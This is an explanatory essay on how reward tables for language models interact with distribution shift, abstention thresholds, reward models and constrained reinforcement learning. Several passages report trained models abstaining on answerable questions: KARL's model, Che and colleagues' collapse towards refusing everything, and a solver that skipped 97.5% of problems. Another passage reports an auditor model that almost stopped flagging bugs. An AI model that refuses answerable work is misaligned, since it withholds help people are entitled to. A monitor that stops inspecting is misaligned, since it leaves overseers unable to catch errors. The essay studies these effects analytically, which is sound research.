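# Why a reward table fitted to one distribution can express different preferences on another

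## What is a principal's value table, and how does training use it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its actions with a number, called the reward, and adjusting the system so that behaviour with higher rewards becomes more frequent. Developers of language models apply it after a model has learned to continue text, for example to make the model more accurate or more likely to admit ignorance. They can write the rewards by hand, as a short list of scores for different outcomes, or fit a second model to human judgements and use its output as the reward.

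The *principal* is the person or organisation whose preferences the training should serve, such as a company that runs an assistant for its customers. The system's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do in each situation. For a language model, the policy assigns a probability to every possible reply to a given text. The *distribution* is the set of situations the system meets and how often each one comes up.

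The running example is a simple assistant that either answers a factual question or abstains by replying "I don't know". A principal might score a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.

### Preferences, value table and reward profile

Writers often use the word "reward" for three things. The first is the principal's actual preferences, or what the principal would choose in any situation, including those nobody has thought of yet. The second is the *value table*, the principal's own scores for each kind of outcome, used to judge behaviour. The third is the *reward profile*, the numbers the system receives during training.

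Many papers need only two of these. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) writes $r^*$ for the designer's true preferences and $\hat{r}$ for the proxy that the agent optimises, on the ground that preferences are too complex to specify exactly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants. The designer wrote it with certain training scenarios in mind, so it is good evidence about what they want in those scenarios and weaker evidence about what they want in others.

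The further distinction, between the scores that judge behaviour and the rewards that shape it, is older. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, treats the choice of an agent's internal rewards as a separate optimisation problem, judged by the designer's goals. A limited learner may meet those goals better when its rewards differ from them. It can therefore be useful to make the profile differ from the table deliberately, but any difference between the table and the principal's preferences is an error in recording those preferences.

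Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, keep the two sets of numbers separate. They train two language models, a solver that writes a program or abstains and an auditor that tries to expose a bug in the program. The table below compares the principal's scores with the solver's rewards under the default profile.

| Outcome | Value table | Solver's reward |
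|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, not flagged by the auditor | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, flagged | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Abstention | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Correct answer, flagged | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, not flagged | −1.0 | 0.1 |

The principal is fairly content with a caught error, but the solver loses a full point for it. An uncaught error is the worst outcome in the value table, but the solver receives +0.1 for it, the same as for abstaining. During training, a controller switches among eight such reward profiles for the solver to find those that produce behaviour scoring well under the value table, which stays fixed. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more probable, and the model need not reason about rewards.

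Copying the value table into the reward profile does not guarantee the behaviour that the table favours. *KARL* (2026) examines training with rewards of +1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers. The procedure samples a group of replies to each question and compares them. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining always has the higher reward, and these groups dominated what the model learned about abstention. Early in training, the model began to abstain far too much, and it did not recover. A principal with exactly those values would have preferred a model that answered the questions it could. Developers can also adjust the abstention reward deliberately. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several models and datasets, doing so directly controls the trade-off between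 accuracy and fewer false answers.

### Principal value is an average over a distribution

*Principal value*, or PV, is the average score that a policy's behaviour earns under the value table on a given distribution. For the assistant it comes to

$$\mathrm{PV}(\pi)=\sum_{x}\mu(x)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid x)\sum_{o}P(o\mid x,a)\,V(o)$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the frequency of question $x$, $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ on that question, $P(o\mid x,a)$ is the probability that outcome $o$ follows, and $V(o)$ is that outcome's entry in the value table. In Agarwal and colleagues' general definition, the value function can depend on the prompt, but their table has the same five numbers for every prompt.

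Suppose the assistant answers every question, and is right on 90% of easy ones and 30% of hard ones. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0, the assistant averages 0.8 on easy questions and −0.4 on hard ones. If 80% of the questions are easy, its PV is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If 20% are easy, its PV is −0.16, which is lower than the 0 it would get by never answering. The table and the policy are the same in both cases. An assistant that could recognize the easy questions and answered only those would beat both policies on either mixture, with PVs of 0.64 and 0.16.

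The public benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) works this way. It puts 6,000 questions on 42 topics to language models, scores each reply +1, 0 or −1, and multiplies the average by 100 to give an index. At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but about 39% of Grok 4's replies and 49% of GPT-5's were wrong, so their indices were near 0 and −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly but came first with 4.8 because it made fewer errors. A model that abstained from every question would have placed fourth among the 36 models. The questions are hard by design, and Jackson and colleagues warn that their grouping of models by knowledge and reliability may not hold on question sets of different difficulty.

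### Which changes to the numbers matter

Multiplying every entry of a value table by the same positive constant changes no decision, and neither does adding the same constant to every outcome of a one-step choice. If each $V(o)$ becomes $kV(o)+c$, with $k>0$, each policy's PV becomes $k\,\mathrm{PV}+c$ because the probabilities sum to one, so the policies keep the same ranking. For example, strategies for answering an exam rank the same whether a right answer, a blank and a wrong answer earn 2, 1 and 0 marks or +1, 0 and −1.

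What survives these changes is the *break-even confidence*, the chance of being right at which answering and abstaining score the same. Write $R$, $A$ and $W$ for the scores of a right answer, an abstention and a wrong one. Answering scores $pR+(1-p)W$ on average when the chance of being right is $p$, and this equals $A$ when

$$p^*=\frac{A-W}{R-W}$$

A constant added to every score cancels within the numerator and within the denominator, and a factor multiplying every score cancels in the ratio. For scores of +1, 0 and −1 the break-even is 0.5, and *TIAR* (2026) notes that this holds however difficult the questions are.

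Applied to the solver and auditor, the formula shows how far a reward profile can depart from a value table. If the auditor flags nothing, the value table favours answering only when the solver's chance of being right exceeds 0.55. Under the default rewards, however, a wrong answer then earns the solver no less than abstaining, so it does best by answering whenever it has any chance of being right. If the auditor flags every wrong answer and no correct ones, the value table favours always answering, because even a caught error (0.5) is worth more than an abstention (0.1), while the reward profile favours answering only when the chance of being right exceeds 0.55.

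Other numerical changes do alter decisions, even when the order of the outcomes stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues read their numbers more as a ranking than as magnitudes, but an average depends on the magnitudes. Lowering the score of an uncaught error from −1 to −9 preserves the ranking but raises the break-even confidence with a silent auditor from 0.55 to 0.91.

The two changes are harmless only under some conditions. If the assistant may ask clarifying questions before it answers, an extra point for every turn favours long conversations. Scale matters too when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives the standard objective for language models as expected reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of that distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Doubling all the rewards then has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$.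 Agarwal and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero.

The case for putting preferences on such a scale rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that if a person's preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant mixtures, that person acts to maximise the average of some utility function. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold for the human judgements used to train language models, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can be circular, and have many dimensions that are collapsed into one number. This objection is stronger against scores for open-ended writing than against a table with three or five outcomes, where a principal can at least inspect every comparison.

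### A reward model is a very large table with learned entries

No principal can list a score for every possible essay or piece of advice, so training uses a *reward model*, a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes this approach as learning what to achieve separately from learning how to achieve it. The paper assumes that for many tasks people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it.

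The usual data are comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt, perhaps a precise explanation of why the sky is blue and a vague one, and picks the better. The *Bradley–Terry model*, from 1952, turns such choices into scores. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it, each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Setting $p_i=e^{r_i}$ gives

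$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j)\quad\text{with}\quad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting means choosing the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$. For each comparison, this loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

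For the assistant, suppose that annotators prefer a right answer to "I don't know" three times in four, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer nine times in ten. The score differences must then be $\ln 3\approx1.10$ and $\ln 9\approx2.20$. With a wrong answer at 0, an abstention scores 2.20 and a right answer 3.30, and the break-even confidence is exactly two thirds. Nobody chose that threshold. It comes from how consistently the annotators agreed, which is a different quantity from how much a wrong answer costs the principal. (Annotators also differ from one another, which a single score conceals.)

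Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small final layer that outputs one number to a language model. The result resembles a value table with a row for every possible pair of prompt and answer. But annotators never compared most of these pairs, so the network fills in their values by generalising from the pairs they did compare. Unlike entries in a table on paper, the values also all depend on the same parameters, so retraining the model to correct one can change many others.

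### Four things that can shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations used for fitting and those encountered later. The term covers several changes, and the formula for PV helps to separate them because each alters a different factor.

The inputs $\mu(x)$ can change, as when an assistant tuned on school questions starts answering specialists' questions. The consequences of actions, $P(o\mid x,a)$, can change while the inputs stay the same. For example, if a firm removes the human reviewer who used to catch wrong answers, those answers now reach the customer. The policy $\pi$ changes by design during training, and after many updates the assistant may write long, confident replies of a kind that no annotator saw when the reward model was trained. Finally, the preferences that $V$ should record can change. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback,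 Adaptation*, give the example of a household robot trained to "get the fruit" with apples as the goal, whose user wants any fruit. They note that a training reward often under-specifies what the user wanted, so an apparent change of preference may be an old preference that training never recorded.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify shifts more finely, by whether the change is in the starting states, the observations, the execution of the policy, the dynamics of the environment, or the reward. They also insist that a mismatch between old data and a newly updated policy is not evidence that the environment has changed. In published benchmarks and in their own small grid-world experiments, the ranking of training methods depended on which component shifted, and no method was best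 in every case. A developer therefore can't infer from a system's handling of unfamiliar inputs that it will also cope when its actions have different consequences.

### Two senses of calibration

*Value calibration* means choosing a table's numbers so that behaviour the principal prefers gets higher scores. *Calibrated confidence* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the answers the assistant gives with 70% confidence are right. Agarwal and colleagues mean value calibration when they attribute a drop in PV on harder programming problems to calibration.

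Either the value table or the assistant's confidence can be wrong while the other is right. Suppose an assistant has perfectly calibrated confidence, and its table gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It will answer questions on which it is 60% sure, and four in ten of those answers will be wrong. A principal who runs a medicines helpline would probably find this intolerable, and better probabilities would not help, because the fault lies in the table. Now suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, which raises the break-even confidence to 0.9, and this is what the principal wants. An assistant that reports 95% confidence on questions it gets right 70% of the time will still answer them, and will lose an average of 2 points per question because its confidence is too high.

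*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a test in which each question's instructions state a confidence threshold $t$ and the scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds $t$. An examiner can vary $t$ and check whether the model's accuracy and error rates change accordingly. The paper allows the choice of $t$ to be somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalty would reflect the real-world harm of a mistake, but that harm depends on the problem, the application and its users.

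## How can unchanged numbers come to express different preferences?

Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver that earned a lower PV than less cautious systems on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems. They concluded that, under distribution shift, "the same principal value table can encode different true preferences". One could object that a value table records what the principal thinks of each outcome, and that an uncaught bug is equally bad whether the problem was easy or hard. On this view, a table that was right before doesn't need to change for harder problems.

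The objection holds if the table's rows capture everything that matters to the principal and the system's confidence is calibrated. PV is then a sum over questions with nonnegative weights $\mu(x)$. Whether it is better to answer or abstain on a question depends on the table and the chance of being right, not on how common the question is. Answering when confidence exceeds the break-even therefore maximises every term, so it is the best rule whatever the weights. The assistant that answered only easy questions was the best on both of the earlier mixtures, and its lower PV on the harder one was not evidence of a bad table.

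Elkan (2001) gives the matching result for two-class classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Any table of four costs reduces to a single probability threshold, as long as a wrong label always costs more than a right one.

The assumptions can fail in several ways, however, and only some of the failures are a reason to change the table.

### The same scores with a different auditor

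The break-even confidences worked out earlier for the coding solver covered only an auditor that flags nothing and one that flags every wrong program. For the cases in between, let $c$ be the share of wrong programs that the auditor catches, and suppose it never flags a correct one. Under the value table, a wrong program then scores $-1+1.5c$ on average, and the break-even confidence becomes

$$p^*_{\text{table}}=\frac{1.1-1.5c}{2-1.5c}$$

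Under the default reward profile, a wrong program earns the solver $0.1-1.1c$ on average, which gives

$$p^*_{\text{profile}}=\frac{1.1c}{0.9+1.1c}$$

Agarwal and colleagues do not publish break-even confidences, but these follow from their two sets of numbers.

| Catch rate | Break-even under the value table | Break-even under the default rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
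| 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.73 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 1 | always attempt | 0.55 |

As the auditor improves, the solver should attempt more problems under the value table but fewer under the reward profile. The two agree only when the auditor catches about 42% of wrong programs. When it catches more than 73%, a wrong program is worth more to the principal on average than an abstention, so under the table the solver should attempt every problem, even those it cannot solve. If the auditor catches half of the wrong programs but also flags a fifth of the correct ones, these false alarms raise the table's break-even from 0.28 to 0.35.

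The catch rate can change during training. Harder problems may make it harder to write a test that reveals a bug, and the auditor's training changes how often it inspects. In the run that kept the default profile throughout, the solver became more competent, so the auditor earned little by inspecting and almost stopped. Agarwal and colleagues found that a checkpoint from midway through the run declined to flag 99.7% of the time. When so few bugs are caught, the value table and the rewards imply very different thresholds.

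The principal values the five outcomes the same way in every row above, but attempts lead to different mixtures of them. A solver that learned its threshold alongside one auditor will therefore use the wrong threshold alongside another. Fixing this requires measuring the catch rate again and recomputing the threshold from the old table.

A principal with a coarser table would not have this option. If the only rows were "right", "wrong" and "abstained", the score for "wrong" would have to be the average $-1+1.5c$, which would be out of date once the auditor changed.

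### A row can average over different situations

Almost every row of a value table groups together cases that the principal would score differently. Suppose a principal values an abstention at −0.5 on easy questions, where it annoys users, and at 0.3 on hard ones, where it saves them from a bad guess, but the table has a single row for abstaining. If a quarter of the questions are easy, the average value is 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.1. If only 5% are easy, it is 0.26. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the confidence at which answering and abstaining are worth the same rises from 0.55 to 0.63. The principal's view of each question is unchanged, but an entry of 0.1 no longer matches the average value they place on abstaining.

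The averaged entry is wrong for both kinds of question even on the original mixture. The right break-evens are 0.25 for easy questions and 0.65 for hard ones, so a threshold of 0.55 is much too cautious on the easy questions and somewhat too bold on the hard ones. Refitting the entry to 0.26 after the shift improves decisions on the hard questions but worsens them on the remaining easy ones. Separate rows for easy and hard questions would fix both problems and would need no refitting when the mixture changed again.

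The relevant average covers the questions on which the assistant abstains, and these are not a random sample. Suppose that on the original mixture it abstains on 20% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones. Easy questions then make up only one in thirteen of its abstentions, and an abstention is worth 0.24 on average instead of 0.1. As training changes where the assistant abstains, the correct entry changes even though the inputs stay the same.

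In Elkan's example, a bank that refuses a card payment gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 by annoying the customer if it was legitimate. If the bank approves the payment, it loses the whole amount to fraud or earns 2% on a legitimate purchase. It should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. If the bank used a single score for "approved a fraud", based on the average payment, it would approve too many fraudulent payments once customers began to make larger purchases.

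### A penalty can stand in for a target

Some principals have no view on how bad one error is but know how many errors they can handle. Imagine a firm whose staff can correct wrong answers on up to 10% of the questions its assistant receives. The firm wants as many right answers as possible within that limit. Write $a(p)=1$ if the assistant answers when its chance of being right is $p$, and $a(p)=0$ if it abstains. With a limit $B$ on the share of questions answered wrongly, the standard method for such problems is to maximise

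$$\mathbb{E}[a(p)\,p]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[a(p)(1-p)]-B\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. Each answered question contributes $p-\lambda(1-p)$, so the assistant should answer when $p>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This is the same rule as for a table with +1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and $-\lambda$ for wrong ones. But here $\lambda$ is a price: it is the number of extra right answers the firm would get, at the margin, for each extra wrong one it tolerated. The price depends on the supply of answerable questions.

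Suppose the assistant's confidence is calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it answers above a threshold $t$, the share of questions it gets wrong is

$$\int_t^1(1-p)\,dp=\frac{(1-t)^2}{2}$$

Setting this to 0.1 gives $t=0.55$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)=1.24$. The assistant answers 45% of the questions.

Suppose the questions become harder, so that confidence has density $2(1-p)$ and averages a third instead of a half. With the penalty still at 1.24, the assistant answers 20% of the questions and gets 6% of all questions wrong. The firm's staff have time to spare, and its customers receive fewer answers than it intended. To use the full 10%, the firm must lower the penalty to 0.88, which raises the share answered to 28%.

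Harder questions call for a lighter penalty here because the firm counts errors per question received. If it had instead limited errors as a share of answers given, the same shift would have raised that share from 22% to 30%, and the penalty would have had to rise to 1.98. The table doesn't show which limit the 1.24 came from, so nobody could tell from the table alone whether to raise or lower it.

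*Constrained reinforcement learning* avoids this by keeping the limit as the fixed quantity and adjusting the multiplier during training. If $w$ is the measured share of wrong answers, a simple update is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(w-B)\big)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. On the harder questions, $w$ starts at 0.06, below the limit, so the update lowers the penalty from 1.24 towards 0.88.

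Some penalties, though, measure harm rather than being set to keep the number of errors at a target. If each wrong answer from a medicines helpline does about the same harm however many others there are, the penalty should stay the same when the questions get harder. The principal then wants the helpline to answer fewer of them. One way to find out which kind of penalty applies is to ask the principal whether they would want the penalty per error or the number of errors to stay the same if the questions became harder.

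### Fitted numbers absorb frequencies

So far, somebody has written down the numbers. When a developer instead fits a decision rule to data, the rule mixes the values with the frequencies in the data. Classification is the simplest example.

Suppose the assistant drafts an answer and then decides whether to send it, using some evidence $e$, such as how far several sampled replies agree. Let $b$ be the *base rate*, here the share of drafts that are right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a draft is right are

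$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{P(e\mid\text{right})}{P(e\mid\text{wrong})}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}$$

With a penalty $\lambda$ for wrong answers, sending the draft pays when these odds exceed $\lambda$, or equivalently when

$$\frac{P(e\mid\text{right})}{P(e\mid\text{wrong})}>\lambda\cdot\frac{1-b}{b}$$

Only the product on the right matters. Tripling the odds that a draft is wrong has the same effect on the rule as tripling the penalty. Elkan turns this equivalence into a recipe for algorithms that cannot take costs into account directly. If an algorithm's classifiers use a threshold $p_0$ and the developer wants $p^*$, the number of negative training examples (here, wrong drafts) should be multiplied by

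$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\cdot\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

To move from 0.5 to 0.9, the developer would make the wrong drafts nine times as numerous.

The same equivalence explains how a fixed rule can appear to express different preferences. Suppose 60% of drafts are right and the penalty is 1. The assistant should send a draft when the evidence ratio exceeds 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the developer stores that cut-off. Later the questions become harder, and only 20% of drafts are right. At the stored cut-off, the odds of being right are now 0.67 × 0.25 = 0.17, so the assistant sends drafts with as little as a 14% chance of being correct. An observer who knew the true chances would infer that the principal considers a wrong answer only a sixth as bad as a right answer is good. This happens because the stored cut-off combines the penalty, which hasn't changed, with a base rate that no longer applies.

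Elkan also shows how to correct the probabilities without changing the values, by multiplying the old odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old base-rate odds. This works only if the base rate is all that changed, so that right drafts produce the same evidence as before and so do wrong ones. Harder questions could easily break that condition. If they are hard because of a common misconception, sampled replies may agree and all be wrong, which makes agreement weaker evidence of correctness than before. For the standard methods of the time, Elkan generally advised learning probabilities from the data as given and applying the costs afterwards. Whether or not this improves accuracy, it lets a developer update the probabilities or the costs alone.

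Economists know a more general form of the problem as *state-dependent utility*. Suppose an outcome's worth depends on the state of the world, as an umbrella's does on the weather. A person with beliefs $P(s)$ and utilities $U(s,\cdot)$ ranks each act $f$ by $\sum_s P(s)\,U(s,f(s))$. Now choose any positive number $k(s)$ for each state, and define

$$Q(s)=\frac{P(s)\,k(s)}{Z},\qquad V(s,\cdot)=\frac{U(s,\cdot)}{k(s)}$$

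where $Z$ makes the new probabilities sum to one. Each product $Q(s)V(s,\cdot)$ equals the old product divided by $Z$, so every act keeps its rank. The person's choices therefore reveal only the product of probability and utility, and very different pairs of beliefs and values can lie behind them.

For example, two assistants could both be indifferent between answering and abstaining, one because it assumes an even chance of being right and a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, and the other because it assumes a 90% chance and a penalty of 9. If both then learn that the true chance is 70%, the first should answer and the second should abstain.

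*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes state-dependent utility as the main problem for identifying a person's beliefs from their preferences. The usual response is to assume that some outcomes are worth the same in every state. A value table with one row for abstentions relies on this assumption, which was false for the principal who disliked abstentions on easy questions.

More information can replace the assumption. *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* (Wakker, 1987) summarises the solution from *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983). Under that solution, the probabilities become unique if we also know what the person would prefer under a hypothetical distribution over the states. A developer could use this idea by asking the principal what the assistant should do if, say, nine questions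 in ten were hard. Because the question fixes the frequencies, the developer can learn more about the principal's values from the answer.

### Fixed abstention rewards in practice

Several studies from 2026 examine how models behave when given fixed scores for answering and abstaining. In many of them, the threshold implied by the scores poorly predicts what the model does.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used no training. Its prompt announced the payoffs, usually +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", asked for a confidence estimate, and added some principles about honesty. With these payoffs, answering and abstaining break even at a 0.7 chance of being right, so a calibrated model that maximised them would be wrong in fewer than 30% of the answers it gave, on any mixture of questions. GPT-5 mini, tested on 14,267 factual questions from the PopQA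 dataset, was wrong in 36% of its answers overall and in about 53% of those about subjects whose Wikipedia pages are rarely viewed.

GPT-5 mini's total score works out to about 0.49 points per question on the third of the questions with the most popular subjects and 0.18 on the third with the least popular. Always abstaining would have earned 0.4 on both. On the least popular third, that would have more than doubled the model's score, although the payoffs and instructions were the same as on the most popular third.

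Misplaced confidence is part of the explanation, but the model also made little use of the size of the payoffs. In a version without the honesty principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which raises the break-even confidence from 0.7 to 0.994. The share of given answers that were wrong barely moved, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they raised the abstention payoff to 40, so that no answer could be worth giving, the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. Offering a payoff of 0.2 for abstaining cut the share of questions answered from 85% to 69%, but raising that payoff to 0.6 changed almost nothing. The model treated the payoffs more as a sign that abstaining was acceptable than as amounts to weigh against each other.

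Training on the payoffs creates a different problem. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse scores of +1, $-\lambda$ and 0. A model that could adjust its behaviour on each question independently would approach the correct threshold. Real models share parameters across questions, so losing points on hard questions also makes them less likely to answer easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that training then drifts towards refusing everything under certain conditions, one of which is that answering every question would lose points on average.

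The drift is hard to reverse. If the model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the reward's effect on $v$ is proportional to $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, which approaches zero as answers become rare. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model contains the same factor, so its pull back towards answering also approaches zero.

As a result, how the model treats one question depends on which others are in the training set. In one simulation by Che and colleagues, half the questions have a 90% chance of a right answer and half have a 20% chance. The average is 55%, so with a penalty of 1, answering every question gains points on average and there is no collapse. If 70% of the questions were hard, the average would fall to 41% and the condition for collapse would hold, even though answering an easy question would still gain as many points on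 average as before.

The researchers also tested the prediction on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. Removing the reward signal from only the low-accuracy questions kept the median at 1.000. The researchers had built the training mixtures to meet the condition, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary training. In a single training run of a larger model, the probability of answering fell in the same way but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

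Some training procedures also remove the effect of the penalty's size. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several replies to a question, subtracts their average reward from each and divides the result by their standard deviation. In a group of eight with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer scores −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 100. A single right answer among seven abstentions scores +2.65. When answers are rare, gains and losses therefore count equally, and the effective break-even is 0.5. Che and colleagues give the example of a penalty of 4.5, which was meant to set the break-even at 0.82.

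The distortion can also make agents too cautious. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained agents that search a text collection before answering. A penalty of 0.1 implies a break-even of only 0.09, yet with standard normalisation the agents abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. With no penalty, training instead reduced abstention on questions whose supporting evidence had been deleted, from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

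Agarwal and colleagues met the same problem when they trained a solver without an auditor, using rewards of 1 for a correct program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for abstaining. With these rewards, attempting a problem is better than abstaining when the chance of success is above 10%. When Agarwal and colleagues forced another solver from the same study to attempt all the validation problems, which they had kept out of training, it got 42% right, so attempts were well worth making. Yet the solver trained on these rewards abstained on 97.5% of validation samples and on all 400 LiveCodeBench tasks. A likely cause is the use of GRPO with normalisation.

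*TIAR* adjusts the incentive to abstain according to how hard each question is. If a fraction $\hat p$ of the attempts in a group is right, the method adds $1-2\hat p$ to the normalised score of each abstention. The adjustment is positive when $\hat p$ is below 0.5 and negative when it is above, so it strengthens the incentive to abstain on hard questions and to answer easy ones, but leaves the break-even point unchanged. It therefore does not represent a principal who wants different thresholds for different questions. The gain is also not large. In a single training run, the method did better than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets.

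Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. During training, the model answers every question and reports its confidence, and it is rewarded for both correctness and accurate confidence. The operator applies a confidence threshold only when the system is in use. With the smaller model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

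Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards give a model the highest expected reward when it both answers as well as it can and reports its confidence honestly. Averaging the rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* evenly over all thresholds gives one such reward. A right answer with reported confidence $c$ earns $c$, and a wrong one earns $c+\ln(1-c)$. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is $c+(1-p)\ln(1-c)$, which is highest at $c=p$. An operator could change the threshold for a model trained this way without retraining it, although its reported confidence would still have to be accurate on the new questions.

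### Which explanation fits the harder coding problems?

On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing reward profiles submitted wrong programs on 57% of tasks, compared with 84% for a baseline trained with fixed binary rewards. Its PV was still lower than the baseline's, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the solver abstaining much more often. They think the balance it had learned between attempting and abstaining did not suit the new level of difficulty, and that the value table probably needs recalibrating.

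A further test by Agarwal and colleagues makes it hard to fault the abstentions. When the solver was forced to attempt the tasks it had skipped, it failed 99% of them. With a 1% chance of success, an attempt is worth more than an abstention under the value table only if the auditor catches over 73% of wrong programs. On the validation problems, where forced attempts failed 86% of the time, the auditor would have to catch over 64%. Under the table, the abstentions were therefore easier to justify on the harder problems than on the familiar ones.

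The attempts look more doubtful. The baseline's overall pass rate was at most 16% and the solver's was lower, so at most 22% of the solver's attempts were right. At that success rate, attempts score better than abstentions on average only if the auditor catches at least 56% of the errors, or more if it also raises false alarms. By the table's rewards, the solver abstained too little if the auditor was weak, and too much only if the auditor was very strong.

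The systems that Agarwal and colleagues compare used different auditors, and the four LiveCodeBench measures they report do not include the catch rate. A solver that attempts everything and is right 15% of the time has a PV of −0.70 with an auditor that never objects. The same solver has a PV of 0.32 with an auditor that catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms. The system trained on the default profile had an auditor that almost never objected, and it scored −0.75. Differences between auditors could therefore produce the reported ranking even if nothing is wrong with the reward table.

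Misjudged confidence probably also plays a part. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which selective predictors, which answer only when sufficiently confident, became overconfident in a new domain, and they consider their result consistent with it. The low success rate of the attempts also fits overconfidence. But overconfidence leads to too many attempts, so it cannot explain a PV lost through too many abstentions.

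If the table is wrong, the entry most likely to be wrong is the 0.5 for a caught error, which is five times the score for an abstention. A caught error is useful if the auditor's test helps somebody repair the program. In a small trial of such repairs, the solver and auditor trained with changing reward profiles fixed 10 programs and broke 13 that had worked, while the pair trained with fixed binary rewards fixed 15 and broke 4. The value of a catch evidently varies, and it may be close to zero when the program was nowhere near a solution. If a caught error on a hopeless problem scored only 0.1, abstaining would never score less than attempting the problem, whatever the catch rate. The 0.5 would then be an average over repairable and hopeless failures that fit the training problems better than the contest ones. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

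The case for the other mechanisms is weaker. Agarwal and colleagues mention tuning the rewards for a desired balance of safety and helpfulness, which would mean choosing the numbers to reach a target, but they state no target. They also wrote the value table by hand, so it cannot reflect frequencies learned through fitting. The solver's learned rule could reflect them, since it was learned from particular problems and a particular series of auditors.

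The principal's preferences might really differ between the two settings. Someone practising for a programming contest may welcome a flawed attempt as a first draft, while someone maintaining a payment system would not. The experiment cannot show this because its only source of preferences was the table, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as one reasonable set. To find out, researchers would have to show people outcomes from both sets of problems and ask them to choose. As an easier first test, they could measure the catch rate on LiveCodeBench, choose the best threshold under the old table, and see whether the people who wrote the table object to the resulting behaviour.

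## Why can two reward functions agree on all the training data and disagree elsewhere?

Often a principal has no reward table to provide, so a developer has to infer the reward from an expert's behaviour or from people's comparisons. With little data, the inferred reward depends on which answers annotators happened to compare. More data helps with that, but some differences between reward functions never show up in the data, however much is collected. A reward function is *identifiable* from a kind of data if an unlimited amount would determine it uniquely, and only *partially identifiable* if several candidates would remain.

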